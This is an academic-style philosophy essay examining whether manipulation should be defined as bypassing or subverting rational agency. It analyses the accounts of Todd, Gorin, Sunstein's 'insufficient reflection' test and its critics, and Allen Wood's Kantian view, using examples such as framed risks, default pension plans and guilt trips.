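# Manipulation as Bypassing Rational Agency, and the Problem of Defining Bypass

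## What is manipulation, and why say that it bypasses reason?

Manipulation is a form of influence that people usually contrast with both rational persuasion and coercion, though its exact definition is in dispute. Rational persuasion means offering someone reasons, evidence or arguments to assess. Coercion means leaving someone no acceptable alternative, typically by force or threat. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, illustrates the two with a pair of people who try to get money from a woman called Valerie without manipulating her. One demands her money or her life. The other works for a charity and points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need.

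Manipulation lies somewhere between these two, and most people can recognise it without a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) builds its examples around Irving, who is trying to influence Tonya (the target). He wants her to do one thing when she plans to do another, and he has already tried giving her reasons and failed. He might make her feel guilty about her preference (a guilt trip), or exaggerate the advantages of his option and play down those of hers. He might convince her that her friends will scorn her if she goes ahead (peer pressure), or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his (gaslighting). Whether some of these tactics count as manipulation depends on the details. If Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, perhaps Irving does not manipulate her by making her feel guilty about it.

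Manipulation is an ancient practice, but Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates the word's first recorded English use in the psychological sense to 1828 and finds no philosophical papers on its meaning before the 1970s. Interest grew in the 2000s, after Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments and employers use "nudges", subtle and non-coercive influences meant to help people choose better. Medical ethicists had reason to care earlier, because they commonly hold that a patient's consent is not valid if the doctor obtained it by manipulation, and so they need a way to tell when a doctor has manipulated a patient.

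### Two questions

That need raises the question of which influences are manipulative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the identification question. The evaluation question is a separate one about what makes manipulation wrong, when it is wrong.

How we define manipulation limits what we can say about whether it is wrong, and vice versa. For example, if manipulation is every influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then the only permissible ways to influence people are rational persuasion and perhaps coercion, which few people would accept.

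Manipulation is also probably not always wrong. If Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, her interrogator, tricks her into revealing where it is, he seems to have manipulated her and to have been right to do it. A common view is therefore that there is a presumption against manipulation, which other considerations can defeat or outweigh. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen denies even this presumption, arguing that much manipulation merely smooths over social awkwardness.

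A moralised definition would make manipulation wrong by definition, just as murder is wrongful killing, and so would answer both questions at once. Philosophers have mostly avoided this kind of definition, with good reason. We would have to know whether Irving had wronged Tonya before we could tell whether he had manipulated her. Philosophers disagree more mildly about how far the word's bad reputation should guide the theory. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, associates one side with Marcia Baron, who thinks a good account must explain why people commonly disapprove of manipulation. Allen Wood, on the other side, prefers a purely descriptive term and a separate moral analysis.

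Manipulation often harms people, but harm does not seem to be a full answer to the evaluation question. A manipulator can benefit the target and intend to, and showing that nudges make people healthier does not settle whether they are manipulative. The way the influence works also seems to matter, and most definitions of manipulation are attempts to identify what is distinctive about it. On trickery accounts, a manipulator leads the target into a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind, as Iago does with Othello. On pressure accounts, a manipulator penalizes refusal in a way that falls short of coercion, as a child does by nagging for an ice cream. On the main rival account, a manipulator bypasses the target's reason.

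### Everyday and wholesale manipulation

Philosophers who write about free will also use the word "manipulation", but for something much stranger than a guilt trip. In one of Alfred Mele's cases, a dean wants an academic called Beth to work harder. He hires psychologists who study what motivates her and then brainwash her, installing the attitudes of a highly productive scholar and erasing whatever values had held her back. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man named Black whose equipment lets him control what happens in another man's brain, and so determine what that man chooses. In cases like these, a person is reprogrammed wholesale by means that nobody has, and the usual intuition is that the victim no longer acts freely.

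"Bypass" has a fairly clear sense in that debate. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes "bypassing views", on which the reprogrammed agent differs from other agents partly because she acquired the relevant attitudes in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her own mental life. Beth's priorities changed because someone replaced them, not because she reconsidered them.

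Everyday manipulation may not be a milder form of the same thing. Todd considers neuroscientists who put a chip in a man's brain and steer him by remote control. They are certainly manipulating him, in the sense that an engineer manipulates the controls of a machine. But it would be odd to call them manipulative, as one might call a colleague or an ex-husband, because they don't have the kind of personal dealings with him in which people show that vice. So testing definitions on brain chips is risky, because a definition might handle every such case correctly and still be no help with Irving's case.

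### The appeal of the bypass idea

The most persuasive example is hypothetical. Suppose that subliminal advertising worked as well as popular stories suggest (it almost certainly does not). A message urging people to drink Coke flashes across a cinema screen too quickly for anyone to notice, and members of the audience later buy Coke because of it. They do not consider whether they are thirsty or would rather have water, so their judgement contributes nothing to the purchase. This looks like a clear case of manipulation, and it would still look like one if the message had urged people to eat vegetables. The idea of bypassing reason therefore both identifies the influence as manipulation and explains what is objectionable about it, without appealing to harm.

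Another argument contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion. Rational persuasion engages a person's reason, and manipulation is different from rational persuasion, so manipulation must work in some way that does not engage reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, reconstructs a moral version. Rational persuasion always engages the target's reason and is benign, or even exemplary, while manipulation is morally suspect. It is then tempting to conclude that manipulation always fails to engage reason properly, and that this failure is what makes it wrong.

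Both arguments are weaker than they look. Coercion also differs from rational persuasion and is also morally suspect, but as Todd observes, a robber relies on his victim's deliberation rather than bypassing it. He gives Valerie a consideration he expects her to find overwhelming, and she has to think, if only briefly, to see that she should hand over the money. So an influence can differ from rational persuasion, and be worse than it, without bypassing the target's reason.

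The idea has nonetheless been very popular. In 1974 Lawrence Stern described manipulation as "subverting or by-passing" a person's rational or moral capacities, and Cohen thinks some version of this description is still the most widely held account of what distinguishes manipulation. Sunstein's test of whether an influence sufficiently engages reflection is related to this account, and so is Wood's Kantian concern with disrespect for rational agency.

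### Bypass, subversion and two standards of reasoning

Stern's formula contains two claims, and both depend on what the rational capacities are. Gorin gives a list of these capacities that is meant to be uncontroversial: the abilities to assess and revise one's beliefs, to weigh options against one's values, to revise those values in light of new information, and to act on the result. Rational agency is a person's standing and ability to govern their own conduct through these capacities.

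An influence bypasses a person's rational capacities when it doesn't engage those capacities at all, as with the subliminal advertiser and Beth's brainwashers. It subverts them when it engages them but makes them work badly. In one of Gorin's examples, two people are on their way to the theatre. One of them never wanted to go and sets off the other's compulsive tendency to check the stove, so she turns back and they miss the play. She had decided to go, perhaps after careful thought, but the compulsion stops her from acting on that decision. In another example, officials who want a bill passed make frightening statements in the media and then present the bill as a security measure. Citizens still think about the bill, but fear leads them to give safety more weight than it deserves.

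Saying that something gets more than it deserves requires a standard for what it deserves. Whether an influence bypassed someone's deliberation seems to be a question of psychological fact, at least in principle. But whether it made the deliberation go badly depends partly on what good deliberation is, and there are two broad kinds of answer to that question.

A procedural standard concerns only how a person reached a conclusion, such as whether their attitudes fit together or whether they used the information available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* describes someone who intends to buy groceries today, believes that this requires getting on a bicycle now, and does not intend to get on the bicycle. We can see the mistake without asking whether the groceries are worth having. A substantive standard also specifies which considerations are reasons, or which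 ends are worth pursuing. The same entry gives the example of gambling one's life savings on a horse race. The gambler's beliefs and intentions may cohere, but the gambler can be criticized for not responding to the very strong reasons against the bet.

Procedural standards can demand more than coherence. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) describes theories on which we have a reason to do something if and only if we would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and going through some process of deliberation. Applied to manipulation, such a theory suggests asking what the target would accept after informed, clear and error-free reflection, or idealised endorsement. Parfit rejected these theories. He held that our reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving, and that a person could know all the other facts, deliberate at length and still want something not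 worth having.

The two standards will often give the same verdict. If the officials invented the threat, the frightened citizens are misinformed, and they also have no good reason to support the bill. The verdicts can differ when the facts are right and the dispute is about how much safety should count against liberty. A citizen who would back the bill after calm and informed reflection passes the procedural test, whatever the bill's merits. But the procedural test may not be fully independent of the substantive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* reports a worry that theories deriving our reasons from what we would want if we were fully coherent may avoid implausible results only by hiding substantive assumptions in their description of the ideally coherent person. Writers on autonomy face the same choice. *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (Knutzen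 2020) contrasts accounts that define autonomy by structure or procedure alone with accounts that also require a capacity to recognise and respond to the norms that apply to one's choices.

### The problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a problem for the bypass definition. If "bypass" is read literally, the definition covers perfect subliminal advertising, hypnosis and brain chips, but misses nearly everything that people ordinarily call manipulation. None of Irving's tactics shuts down Tonya's deliberation; a guilt trip works by giving her something to weigh. If "bypass" is read loosely, to mean any non-rational influence on a decision, the definition covers far too much. It then includes graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, appeals to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, Cohen's customer who smiles at a clerk, and Todd's man who wears cologne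 on a date. We could exclude some of these cases by allowing that appeals to feeling can be rational, since fear is a sensible response to a real danger, and guilt to a real wrong. But then Irving's guilt trip is manipulative if Tonya has done nothing to feel guilty about, and perhaps not if her plan is seriously immoral. To tell these cases apart, we need a standard for when guilt is warranted, and people hoped the definition itself would provide that kind of standard.

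There are ways to resist the second step. Todd suggests that cologne seems harmless partly because it falls within the accepted rules of dating, so anyone who agrees to a date can expect it and take precautions. This is plausible, but if it is right, the line between the cologne and real manipulation depends on social expectations, and the fact that both bypass reason plays no part in the explanation. Other writers narrow "bypass" to particular psychological mechanisms, such as influences that escape conscious attention. Nagging and peer pressure are a problem for that proposal because people usually notice them.

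Defining manipulation as subverting reason, rather than bypassing it, covers more everyday cases. Gorin describes a candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. He needs those voters to reason, because they have to infer that he is like them and treat that as grounds for voting for him. A literal bypass test misses him, but a subversion test may not, since he is counting on them to reason from a false picture of who he is. However, the definition now depends on a standard of good reasoning from the start. Jason Hanna, for example, proposes that manipulators intentionally use non-rational means that affect the target's deliberation "for the worse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such accounts face a difficulty because there are many notions of reason, including procedural and substantive ones, and an influence that makes someone's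 deliberation worse by one notion may leave it no worse by another.

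## What does Sunstein's test of insufficient reflection require?

If manipulators make people reason badly, we need some standard of reasoning well enough. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, tries to supply one with the word "sufficiently". In a draft of *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) proposes that an attempt to influence people's choices is manipulative insofar as it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". He keeps this definition in the published article (Sunstein, 2016).

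Sunstein was trying to improve on earlier formulas. Joseph Raz had written that manipulation "perverts" the way a person reaches decisions, and T. M. Wilkinson that it subverts and insults a person's decision-making. Sunstein is sympathetic to both, but points out that words like "perverts" need defining. We still have to work out which methods pervert a choice and which merely influence it.

### The parts of the definition

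Sunstein counts only attempts to influence choices as manipulation. Snow and cold weather affect what people do without making them deliberate, but nobody intends the effect, so he does not call it manipulation. Taking a friend to lunch to cheer her up is not manipulation either, if you are not trying to get her to decide anything. In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether emotions would spread. Sunstein lists the experiment among his examples of manipulation, and his book *Manipulation* (2025) opens with it. But it fits awkwardly with his restriction to choices, because the researchers wanted to change how users felt, and it is not clear that they were trying to influence any particular choice.

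Under Sunstein's test, an attempt to influence someone is not manipulative if it sufficiently engages or appeals to their capacity for reflection. It appeals to that capacity by giving them something to reflect on, and engages it if they do reflect. A pharmacist's careful leaflet appeals to a patient's judgement even if the patient throws it away. A frightening picture on a cigarette packet may appeal little to judgement, but Sunstein thinks there is a good argument that it is not manipulative if it helps a large part of the population understand the risks better. The test is therefore partly empirical, and Sunstein accepts the implication that one advertisement can manipulate some viewers and not others, depending on whether it makes them think.

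Sunstein describes the manipulated person as choosing without sufficiently assessing the costs and benefits "on the chooser's own terms". The test is therefore closer to a procedural standard than a substantive one. A gambler who stakes his life savings on a horse may be making a terrible choice, but if he thought it over calmly and the bookmaker gave him honest odds, the bookmaker has not manipulated him.

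### Why the definition needs "sufficiently"

Without the word "sufficiently", an influence would be manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage or appeal to reflection. Sunstein finds this version tempting but far too broad. A good friend might describe an option in the most attractive light and in a cheerful voice. A transport department might run a graphic campaign against texting while driving, or a politician might argue for same-sex marriage by evoking the lives of same-sex couples. It is debatable whether these appeal to reflection, but even if they don't, they need not be manipulative.

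Adding "sufficiently" to a requirement normally makes it harder to meet. If a cheerful voice makes no appeal to reflection, it makes no sufficient appeal either, unless the amount that would suffice is zero. So if Sunstein's three examples make no appeal to reflection, "sufficiently" can exclude them only if the amount required varies from case to case and is sometimes zero. He gives no rule for setting the amount. He says the word adds the suggestion that people have been "tricked or fooled", or at least that their capacities have not been "adequately engaged", but "adequately" means the same as "sufficiently".

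The word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's test makes manipulation a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative and a sign warning of deer on a remote road clearly is not, while a vivid presentation about the advantages of a mortgage is somewhere in between. Sunstein thinks the word should be vague, because we cannot tell whether someone has been manipulated without asking how well they were able to deliberate about the question.

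The word also does not concern justification. Police officers who trick would-be kidnappers bypass the kidnappers' deliberation, and Sunstein counts this as justified manipulation. He thus avoids a moralised definition and reaches the natural verdict on Irving's interrogation of Tonya about the bomb.

Finally, the standard is objective. It depends on whether the influencer sufficiently engaged the target's capacities, and the target may be wrong about that. People can be manipulated without ever finding out, or resent good advice that did not manipulate them. However, Sunstein also says that the mark of manipulation is often a "justified sense" of betrayal afterwards, and that the problem arises when people "justly complain" that they did not have a fair chance to decide for themselves. A psychologist could measure how long a customer thought about a mortgage and what she remembered of its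 terms, which would help but would not settle whether she had a fair chance to decide.

This makes it harder to accept Sunstein's claim that the definition requires no controversial views about choice or emotion. He grants that people make many decisions unconsciously. He also grants that emotions may be judgements of value, as Martha Nussbaum argues, but says that manipulators can still influence people without getting them to think much about the values at stake. He adds that people who have no theory of emotion use the word "manipulation" perfectly well, so a definition should not depend on such a theory.

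That seems right for subliminal advertising, which is manipulative on any theory, but it is less convincing for graphic health warnings. A smoker who already knows the statistics may become afraid for the first time when he sees a picture of a diseased lung. If fear can be a way of grasping a danger, perhaps his understanding has improved, but if it is only a feeling that pushes him towards quitting, he has learned nothing. Sunstein mentions the argument that graphic warnings correct a bias that statistics leave in place, which is easier to accept on the first view of fear. He could reply that the case is borderline and that the definition should leave it open. But then the definition is neutral only in cases where the dispute about emotion makes no difference.

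### A tripled risk and a framed loss

Sunstein tests the definition on an example in which officials want people to do something for their health, which he calls X. They announce that anyone who does not do X will triple their chances of dying from heart disease. This is true, but the people they are addressing have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from it, which would rise to 3 in 100,000. People find a tripled risk alarming and would be much less worried if they heard the two figures.

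The risk triples, but it rises by only 2 in 100,000, or 0.002 percentage points. A person's chance of escaping this death falls from 99.999% to 99.997%. If the risk had risen from 10% to 30%, the officials could have used the same word, although the increase would have been ten thousand times as large. Someone deciding whether X is worth the trouble, for example when X means giving up a favourite food, needs to know the size of the increase, which "triple" does not give.

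The officials may still have a good reason to want people to do X. If 50 million people fail to do it, an extra risk of 2 in 100,000 means 1,000 more deaths. Sunstein accepts that saving lives across a large population might justify the announcement. But he still thinks it is reasonable to call the announcement at least mildly manipulative, because the officials chose a description that frightens people and does not sufficiently engage their deliberation.

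His other example relies on loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losing something than about gaining something of equal value. Officials who want people to save energy tell them how much they will lose by not using conservation techniques, instead of how much they would gain by using them. Sunstein thinks there is a good argument that this is not manipulation. He says people's deliberative capacities are still sufficiently involved, since people "remain fully capable of assessing overall effects".

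This reason does not seem to separate the two cases. People who hear that a risk will triple can also assess overall effects if someone gives them the figures. Nor is there any reason to suppose that they think less. Someone who believes that her chance of a fatal heart attack is about to triple may think about little else for a week. The cases differ in the information people are given. If insulating a house saves 300 dollars a year, a householder who hears that he will lose 300 dollars a year by not insulating can work out the gain, because it is the same number. But nobody can get from "triple" to "2 in 100,000" without another fact, which the officials left out.

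This explanation also fits a loss frame that Sunstein thinks was manipulative. After a new Federal Reserve Board rule, banks had to get customers to opt in to costly overdraft programmes, and they sent customers letters with slogans such as "STAY PROTECTED". Sunstein points to the banks' self-interest and the harm to customers. But on his own account neither should settle whether an influence is manipulative, since he thinks people can manipulate others for good ends and leave them better off. A better reason to call the letters manipulative is that "protected" is a misleading description of someone who has signed up to pay high fees. Unlike the insulation message, the letters gave an inaccurate picture of what was at stake.

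### Judgements that need no reflection

Accurate information cannot be the only consideration, because some of our responses do not depend on weighing information. In a footnote, Sunstein considers judgements that are "properly and legitimately automatic", such as an immediate attraction to a food or a person. Someone might try to change such an attraction with vivid pictures or associations. Sunstein concedes that this could be manipulative even though the judgement never called for reflection, and so his definition may not cover every kind of manipulation.

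The footnote weakens the definition more than it first appears to. If the sufficient amount of reflection is whatever suits the judgement in question, then an automatic liking requires none, and the definition would not count any attempt to influence such a liking as manipulative, however cynical. Barnhill (2016) develops this objection in *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think*. Good practical reasoning does not always require deliberation, and we can reasonably like a drink simply because it tastes good and comes in a pretty bottle. But a manipulator can feed "bad inputs" into such a response, for instance by building a spurious association between the drink and happiness. For Barnhill, the fault lies in the input, since more reflection was never required. The objection seems correct, and Sunstein's 2025 book discusses decisions that properly involve no deliberation in the main text of its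 first chapter.

### Why object to insufficient reflection?

Sunstein objects to manipulation on two grounds, which suggest different ways of deciding how much reflection is enough. One is autonomy and dignity. Someone who studies psychology to get her friends to do what she wants is using them as tools, even if she wishes them well. Healthy adults are entitled to be treated as capable of making their own decisions, and being handled like a child or a puppet is humiliating. On this ground, people have reflected enough when the influencer has left them as much say in the decision as respect requires.

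The other ground is welfare. Following John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, Sunstein holds that people generally know more than outsiders do about their own circumstances and tastes. A manipulator keeps this knowledge from guiding their choice. He also likely manipulates them, rather than trying to persuade them, because he is serving his own interests. On this ground, people have reflected enough when they have been able to use what they know.

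The welfare ground supports only a rule of thumb against manipulation. Sunstein says that welfarists should celebrate a manipulator who is benevolent, knows everything relevant and never makes mistakes, though he doubts that many manipulators are like this. If a man is manipulated into buying a car and ends up loving it, a welfarist has little to complain about, but a defender of autonomy can still object. Sunstein counts this as manipulation either way, so he rejects Barnhill's earlier definition, which covers only influences that are typically or probably not in the target's interest. In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein keeps both grounds and now calls the autonomy ground Kantian.

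### The commentators

The *Journal of Marketing Behavior* published seven commentaries with the article. Some commentators mainly wanted a sharper definition. Gatignon and Le Nagard (2016), in *Manipulating Consumers is not Marketing*, thought that Sunstein's account conflated manipulation with the more neutral idea of social influence, and proposed a narrower definition that would exclude some of his "shades" of manipulation. Alba and Zheng (2016), in *> 50 Shades*, sympathised with his difficulties, but struggled to offer recommendations policymakers could act on because of the philosophical and definitional complications.

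Jonathan Baron's *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation* (2016) argues that Sunstein's definition needs to distinguish good reflection from bad. Good reflection is actively open-minded and helps people achieve their goals, while bad reflection may only bolster an option they already favour. If a salesman notices which car you like and spends an hour helping you think of reasons to buy it, you have reflected a great deal, but he may still have manipulated you. This is a serious problem for reading "sufficiently" as "for long enough" or "hard enough".

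The most radical reply came from the psychologist Eldar Shafir (2015), who argues in *Manipulated as a Way of Life* that context shapes nearly all our decisions, usually without our noticing. In one study he describes, a South African lender mailed loan offers at randomly chosen interest rates. Adding a photograph of a smiling woman increased take-up among male clients as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by 4.5 percentage points. Shafir asks what a "manipulation-free" opportunity to choose would even look like. He also thinks that Mill was wrong about how well we know our own interests, and that we should be more willing to manipulate people for their own good.

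One of his examples, an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, bears directly on the loss frame. Some people imagined being 300 dollars richer and then chose between another 100 dollars for certain and an even chance of 200 dollars or nothing. Others imagined being 500 dollars richer and chose between losing 100 dollars for certain and an even chance of losing 200 dollars or nothing. In both versions, the choice was between ending up 400 dollars richer for certain and an even chance of ending up 300 or 500 dollars richer. Most people took the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. The arithmetic is easy, but the different answers suggest that many people did not use it to choose. Sunstein clears the loss frame because people remain "capable" of assessing overall effects. His test should therefore be read as requiring only that capability, since the loss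 frame would often fail if people had to actually make the assessment.

Shafir's evidence shows that "sufficient" reflection cannot mean reflection free from the influence of context, since nobody has ever managed that, but it does not show that all contextual influences are alike. An official has to describe a risk somehow, but he does not have to leave out the figure people need. Shafir also sees no principled way to separate intentional influences from accidental ones, such as the rain that leads interviewers to give applicants lower scores. He has a point about welfare, because a bad decision is just as bad for you if the weather caused it. But rain cannot disrespect anyone, so if respect is also at stake, we have a reason to care whether someone intended the influence.

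Sunstein's reply, *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (2016), separates the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified anyway. Sunstein also insists that we will not understand manipulation if we leave out dignity, whether we treat it as part of welfare or as a separate value. Separating the questions helps with Baron's other request, for a clearer line between good and bad manipulation, because we can draw that line later, when we ask about justification. It helps less with the distinction between good and bad reflection because, if Baron is right, we need that distinction to say what manipulation is.

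### What the 2025 book changes

By 2025 Sunstein no longer relies on a single definition. In the preface to *Manipulation* he writes that no definition captures all of what manipulation is, and he offers "two quite different accounts", one in the opening chapter and one in a later chapter on social pressure. The later chapter is about products that people buy although they wish the products did not exist. He gives an example in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026). University students would want something like 50 or 100 dollars to stay off social media for a month, but many would pay to stay off it if everyone else in their group did too. A student who stays on TikTok because her friends are there may be reasoning well. If a company has manipulated her into this position, as Sunstein thinks companies can, the manipulation does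 not consist in failing to engage her reflection.

Trickery also becomes more prominent. In 2015 it was part of Sunstein's explanation of "sufficiently", and in the book's preface manipulation is "often (not always)" a kind of trickery. In the Academy's interview he leaves out "sufficiently" and defines manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. His example fits this definition badly because it is a guilt trip with nothing hidden. He jokes that he worked on the book for 15 years, and that if people don't like it he will be so sad that he may not be able to cope, with two children and two dogs to think of. A father in the 2015 draft is just as open when he urges his adult child to visit by pointing out that he raised him and may not live much longer. The interview answer may not be a considered revision, and "often (not always)" is probably the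 better guide to what Sunstein thinks.

In the book, Sunstein still rejects a moralised definition, since you might be right to manipulate your spouse to protect her from a serious health risk. But he now adds that his preferred definitions will "embed something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong". He also proposes a legal right against the most egregious forms of manipulation, although he admits in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025) that such a right could easily be too vague or too broad.

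### An amount of thought, a quality of thought, or what the target was owed

Sunstein's verdicts about manipulation do not follow the amount of thought people give a choice, even though he says that "sufficiently" applies to "the degree of reflection and deliberation" and thinks of manipulation as a matter of degree. Default rules are the clearest example. If an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, many of them will stay in out of inertia, without making a conscious choice. Sunstein denies that this is manipulative, provided that nobody hides or suppresses anything, so in this case even no reflection can be sufficient. He argues that some default is unavoidable, and that people do reject defaults they dislike when opting out is easy.

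The quality of thought, unlike the amount, explains the tripled risk, the overdraft letters and Baron's bad reflection, all of which can involve plenty of thinking. But it does not explain the pension plan either, because employees who never think about their pensions do not think about them well. The employer's behavior matters in that case, because the employer told employees what it was doing and gave them an easy way to opt out.

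This suggests that "sufficiently" refers to what the influencer owed the target. Sunstein's language often supports this reading, as when he writes of a "fair chance" to decide, complaints that people make "justly", and "appropriate deference" to their capacities. What we owe people differs from case to case, which would explain why the required amount of reflection can be zero. A driver approaching a deer crossing needs a timely warning, and a friend choosing a restaurant doesn't need you to hide your enthusiasm.

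The kidnappers are a problem for this reading. Sunstein says that wrongdoers like these have forfeited their right to respectful treatment. If so, the police do not owe them a chance to deliberate, and it seems that the police do not manipulate them. Yet Sunstein says that the police do manipulate them. Consent raises the same problem. He imagines an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation, to help him quit. She no longer owes him a chance to think each decision through, but Sunstein would still call what she does manipulation. The best repair is to take "sufficiently" to refer to what we owe a capable adult by default, before we ask whether he has forfeited it or given it up. The police and the wife both have a good excuse for falling short of that default.

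So understood, the definition is not moralised, because manipulation can still be justified, but it is not morally neutral either. Applying it to a new case requires a view about what people owe one another when they try to change each other's minds, and Sunstein's appeals to respect do not provide one. If we say the tripled risk is disrespectful because it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to deliberate, we cannot then explain why the engagement was insufficient just by saying that it was less than respect requires. We would need an independent account of what respect for a person's capacity to reason involves.

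## What does Wood say is owed to a person's rational agency?

Allen Wood, a philosopher best known for his work on Kant, Hegel and Marx, asks how the influence affected the target's way of choosing, whereas Sunstein asks whether the influencer sufficiently engaged the target's reflection. Wood's account appears in "Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation", the opening essay of *Manipulation: Theory and Practice*, a 2014 collection edited by Christian Coons and Michael Weber.

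### The definition

Wood says a person is coerced when she does not choose what she does at all, or when she chooses it because she has no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is subtler because it leaves her with alternatives, though it may make some of them less attractive. Wood compares a manipulator to the driver of a car, which moves under the power of its own engine while the driver decides where it goes. The target likewise has her own desires and makes her own decisions, but the manipulator directs them.

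Wood says manipulative behaviour characteristically influences people's choices "in ways that circumvent or subvert their rational decision-making processes". This is close to Stern's 1974 formula, but Wood adds that such behaviour undermines or disrupts "the ways of choosing that they themselves would critically endorse" if their thinking were "lucid and free of error".

This addition matters because "subvert" has to be defined against a standard of reasoning well, and Wood takes that standard from the target herself, or at least from what she would think under good conditions. This is a form of idealised endorsement, applied to her way of choosing rather than to the choice itself. Suppose an estate agent falsely tells a woman that another couple will make an offer on a house that evening, and she hurriedly buys it. She may love the house and be glad she bought it, but with a clear head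 she would not endorse choosing houses in a panic about invented rivals, so the agent still manipulated her.

The same clause helps with cases of pressure, which are hard for a literal bypass test to handle. A father who buys an ice cream to stop his child's nagging knows exactly what is happening, but he probably would not endorse a policy of feeding his children according to how long they whine.

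Wood joins the two parts of his description with "and", which leaves some doubt about how they are related. The second part may only explain what it means to circumvent or subvert someone's reasoning. Or it may be a further condition, so that an influence that circumvents your reasoning isn't manipulative if you would endorse being influenced that way. The two readings give different results for Sunstein's alcoholic, who asks his wife to help him quit by any means. When he is thinking clearly, he endorses a way of choosing in which she sometimes steers him, so on the second reading she does not manipulate him, though Sunstein thinks she does.

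### Treating humanity as an end

Wood's account is rooted in Kant's principle that we should always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here is roughly rational agency, the capacity to set ends for oneself and pursue them by reasoning. The word "merely" allows for cases like a taxi ride, in which the passenger uses the driver as a means of getting home but the driver has agreed to the trip for his own reasons. In Kant's contrasting example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he cannot. The lender cannot agree to what the borrower is really doing because he does not know what it is.

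According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Hill thought Kant's discussion of the duty to respect others showed that we should try to reason with people and not manipulate them by nonrational techniques. Kant extends this duty to people who are wrong. We should look for whatever truth their judgements contain and explain how the mistake arose, rather than dismiss the judgements as absurd. By contrast, a manipulative salesman won't correct a customer who wrongly believes that the sale ends tonight, because the mistake is useful to him.

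Claudia Mills describes this attitude well when she writes that a manipulator is "interested in reasons not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Unlike someone trying to justify a conclusion, a manipulator need only care whether a reason will work, not whether it is good. This explains how a manipulator can offer reasons without reasoning with anyone. Massimo Renzo also gives a Kantian account, on which manipulators turn people's practical agency against itself.

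Patricia Greenspan (2003) points out that Kantians can object either to a manipulator's ends or to his tactics. A manipulator uses people merely as a means to the extent that they serve ends they do not share and need not adopt. Even if they share the ends, a Kantian can still object to tactics that the people being manipulated would not endorse on reflection. But the Kantian complaint may be trivial. Tom Sawyer, who has to whitewash a fence, pretends to enjoy the work so much that his friends pay him to let them do it. They do not share his end of getting out of the job, but Greenspan treats the case as arguably benign.

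### Facts first and verdicts afterwards

Wood's definition describes an effect on how people choose and does not mention disrespect. He wants moral argument to begin with "objective facts about a situation" that give us good reasons to condemn or approve of something, not merely with our feelings for or against it. He therefore thinks we generally do better to use words like "manipulation" and "coercion" to refer to such facts.

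Wood's usage helps when, for example, two people disagree about a campaign that frightened parents into vaccinating their children. If manipulation is wrongful influence by definition, the one who approves of the campaign has to deny that it was manipulative, and they will end up arguing about a word. On Wood's usage, they could agree about what the campaign did to the parents' thinking and then argue about whether protecting the children justified it. Wood had already taken this approach in *Exploitation* (1995), where he argues that to exploit someone is to make use of her by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which is not wrong by definition. We usually think it wrong because we also believe that treating people this way is shameful, and degrading for them.

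Disrespect for rational agency is not one of Wood's objective facts. A visitor can report that wearing shoes in a certain house is disrespectful without having any opinion about shoes, but a Kantian who says that manipulation disrespects rational agency is not reporting a custom. She means that the manipulator failed to treat rational agency as its value requires, which is a criticism even if something else excuses him. Disrespect can therefore explain why subverting someone's choice is bad, but the explanation would be circular if we also used disrespect to determine whether the choice was subverted.

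Wood's definition is also evaluative, since "subvert" and "error" both imply a standard. This would probably not trouble him. His account of coercion depends on which alternatives are "acceptable", and he says that whether an alternative is acceptable to a particular person in particular circumstances is sometimes an objective fact. So his objective facts can involve values, as long as we can establish them before deciding whether anyone acted wrongly. A doctor who diagnoses malnutrition, for example, relies on a standard of adequate nutrition, but she can make the diagnosis without knowing whether anyone is to blame.

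Whether Wood's definition can work this way depends on the kind of error. The woman who bought the house had a false belief about another couple, and we can establish that without any moral view about estate agents. The vaccination campaign is harder to assess, because people may agree on all the medical facts and still disagree about how frightened a clear-headed parent would be.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

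If manipulation is a matter of what happens to the target, perhaps nobody needs to have intended it. Gerald Harrison (2015), who reviewed the collection for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, takes Wood's account to imply that there can be coercion without a coercer and manipulation without a manipulator. He sees some sense in this, since a person pinned under a tree is equally unable to move whether the wind blew it over or someone pushed it.

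Most philosophers disagree with Wood here. Gorin describes the dominant view as one on which manipulation requires an influencer who "intentionally bypasses or subverts" the target's rational capacities, and Sunstein also insists on intention. But Wood's interest in Marx gives him a reason to want a broader concept. In *Propaganda and Democracy*, Wood (2016) discusses Jason Stanley's work on propaganda and agrees with him that a flawed ideology can spread without a conspiracy. The people who spread it may sincerely believe it, and the people it misleads need not be fools. One of Wood's examples is the idea that measures to protect people from poverty are attacks on freedom.

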